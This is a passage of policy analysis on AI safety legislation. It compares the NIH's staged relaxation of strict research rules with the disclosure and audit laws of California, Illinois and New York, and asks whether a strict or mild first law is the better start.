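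The NIH guidelines show that evidence can also come from starting with strict rules. Scientists began under strict limits, collected evidence while they worked, and persuaded the NIH to relax the rules. A strict first law delays useful work unnecessarily if the danger turns out to be small. For a danger that could kill thousands of people, a first law that proves too mild is the worse mistake, although legislators would still have to know which activity to restrict.

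Illinois gives the first-stage argument some recent support, because it added a compulsory audit less than a year after California passed SB 53. Cooley describes independent verification as building on the earlier disclosure laws. New York moved in the other direction when its legislators cut the maximum penalties, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes, before any company had filed a document under the Act.

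Neither California nor Illinois was responding to evidence from disclosure. Illinois voted for audits before California's first public summary of incident reports was due in January 2027. California published proposals for stricter rules in November 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, which state officials said SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report.
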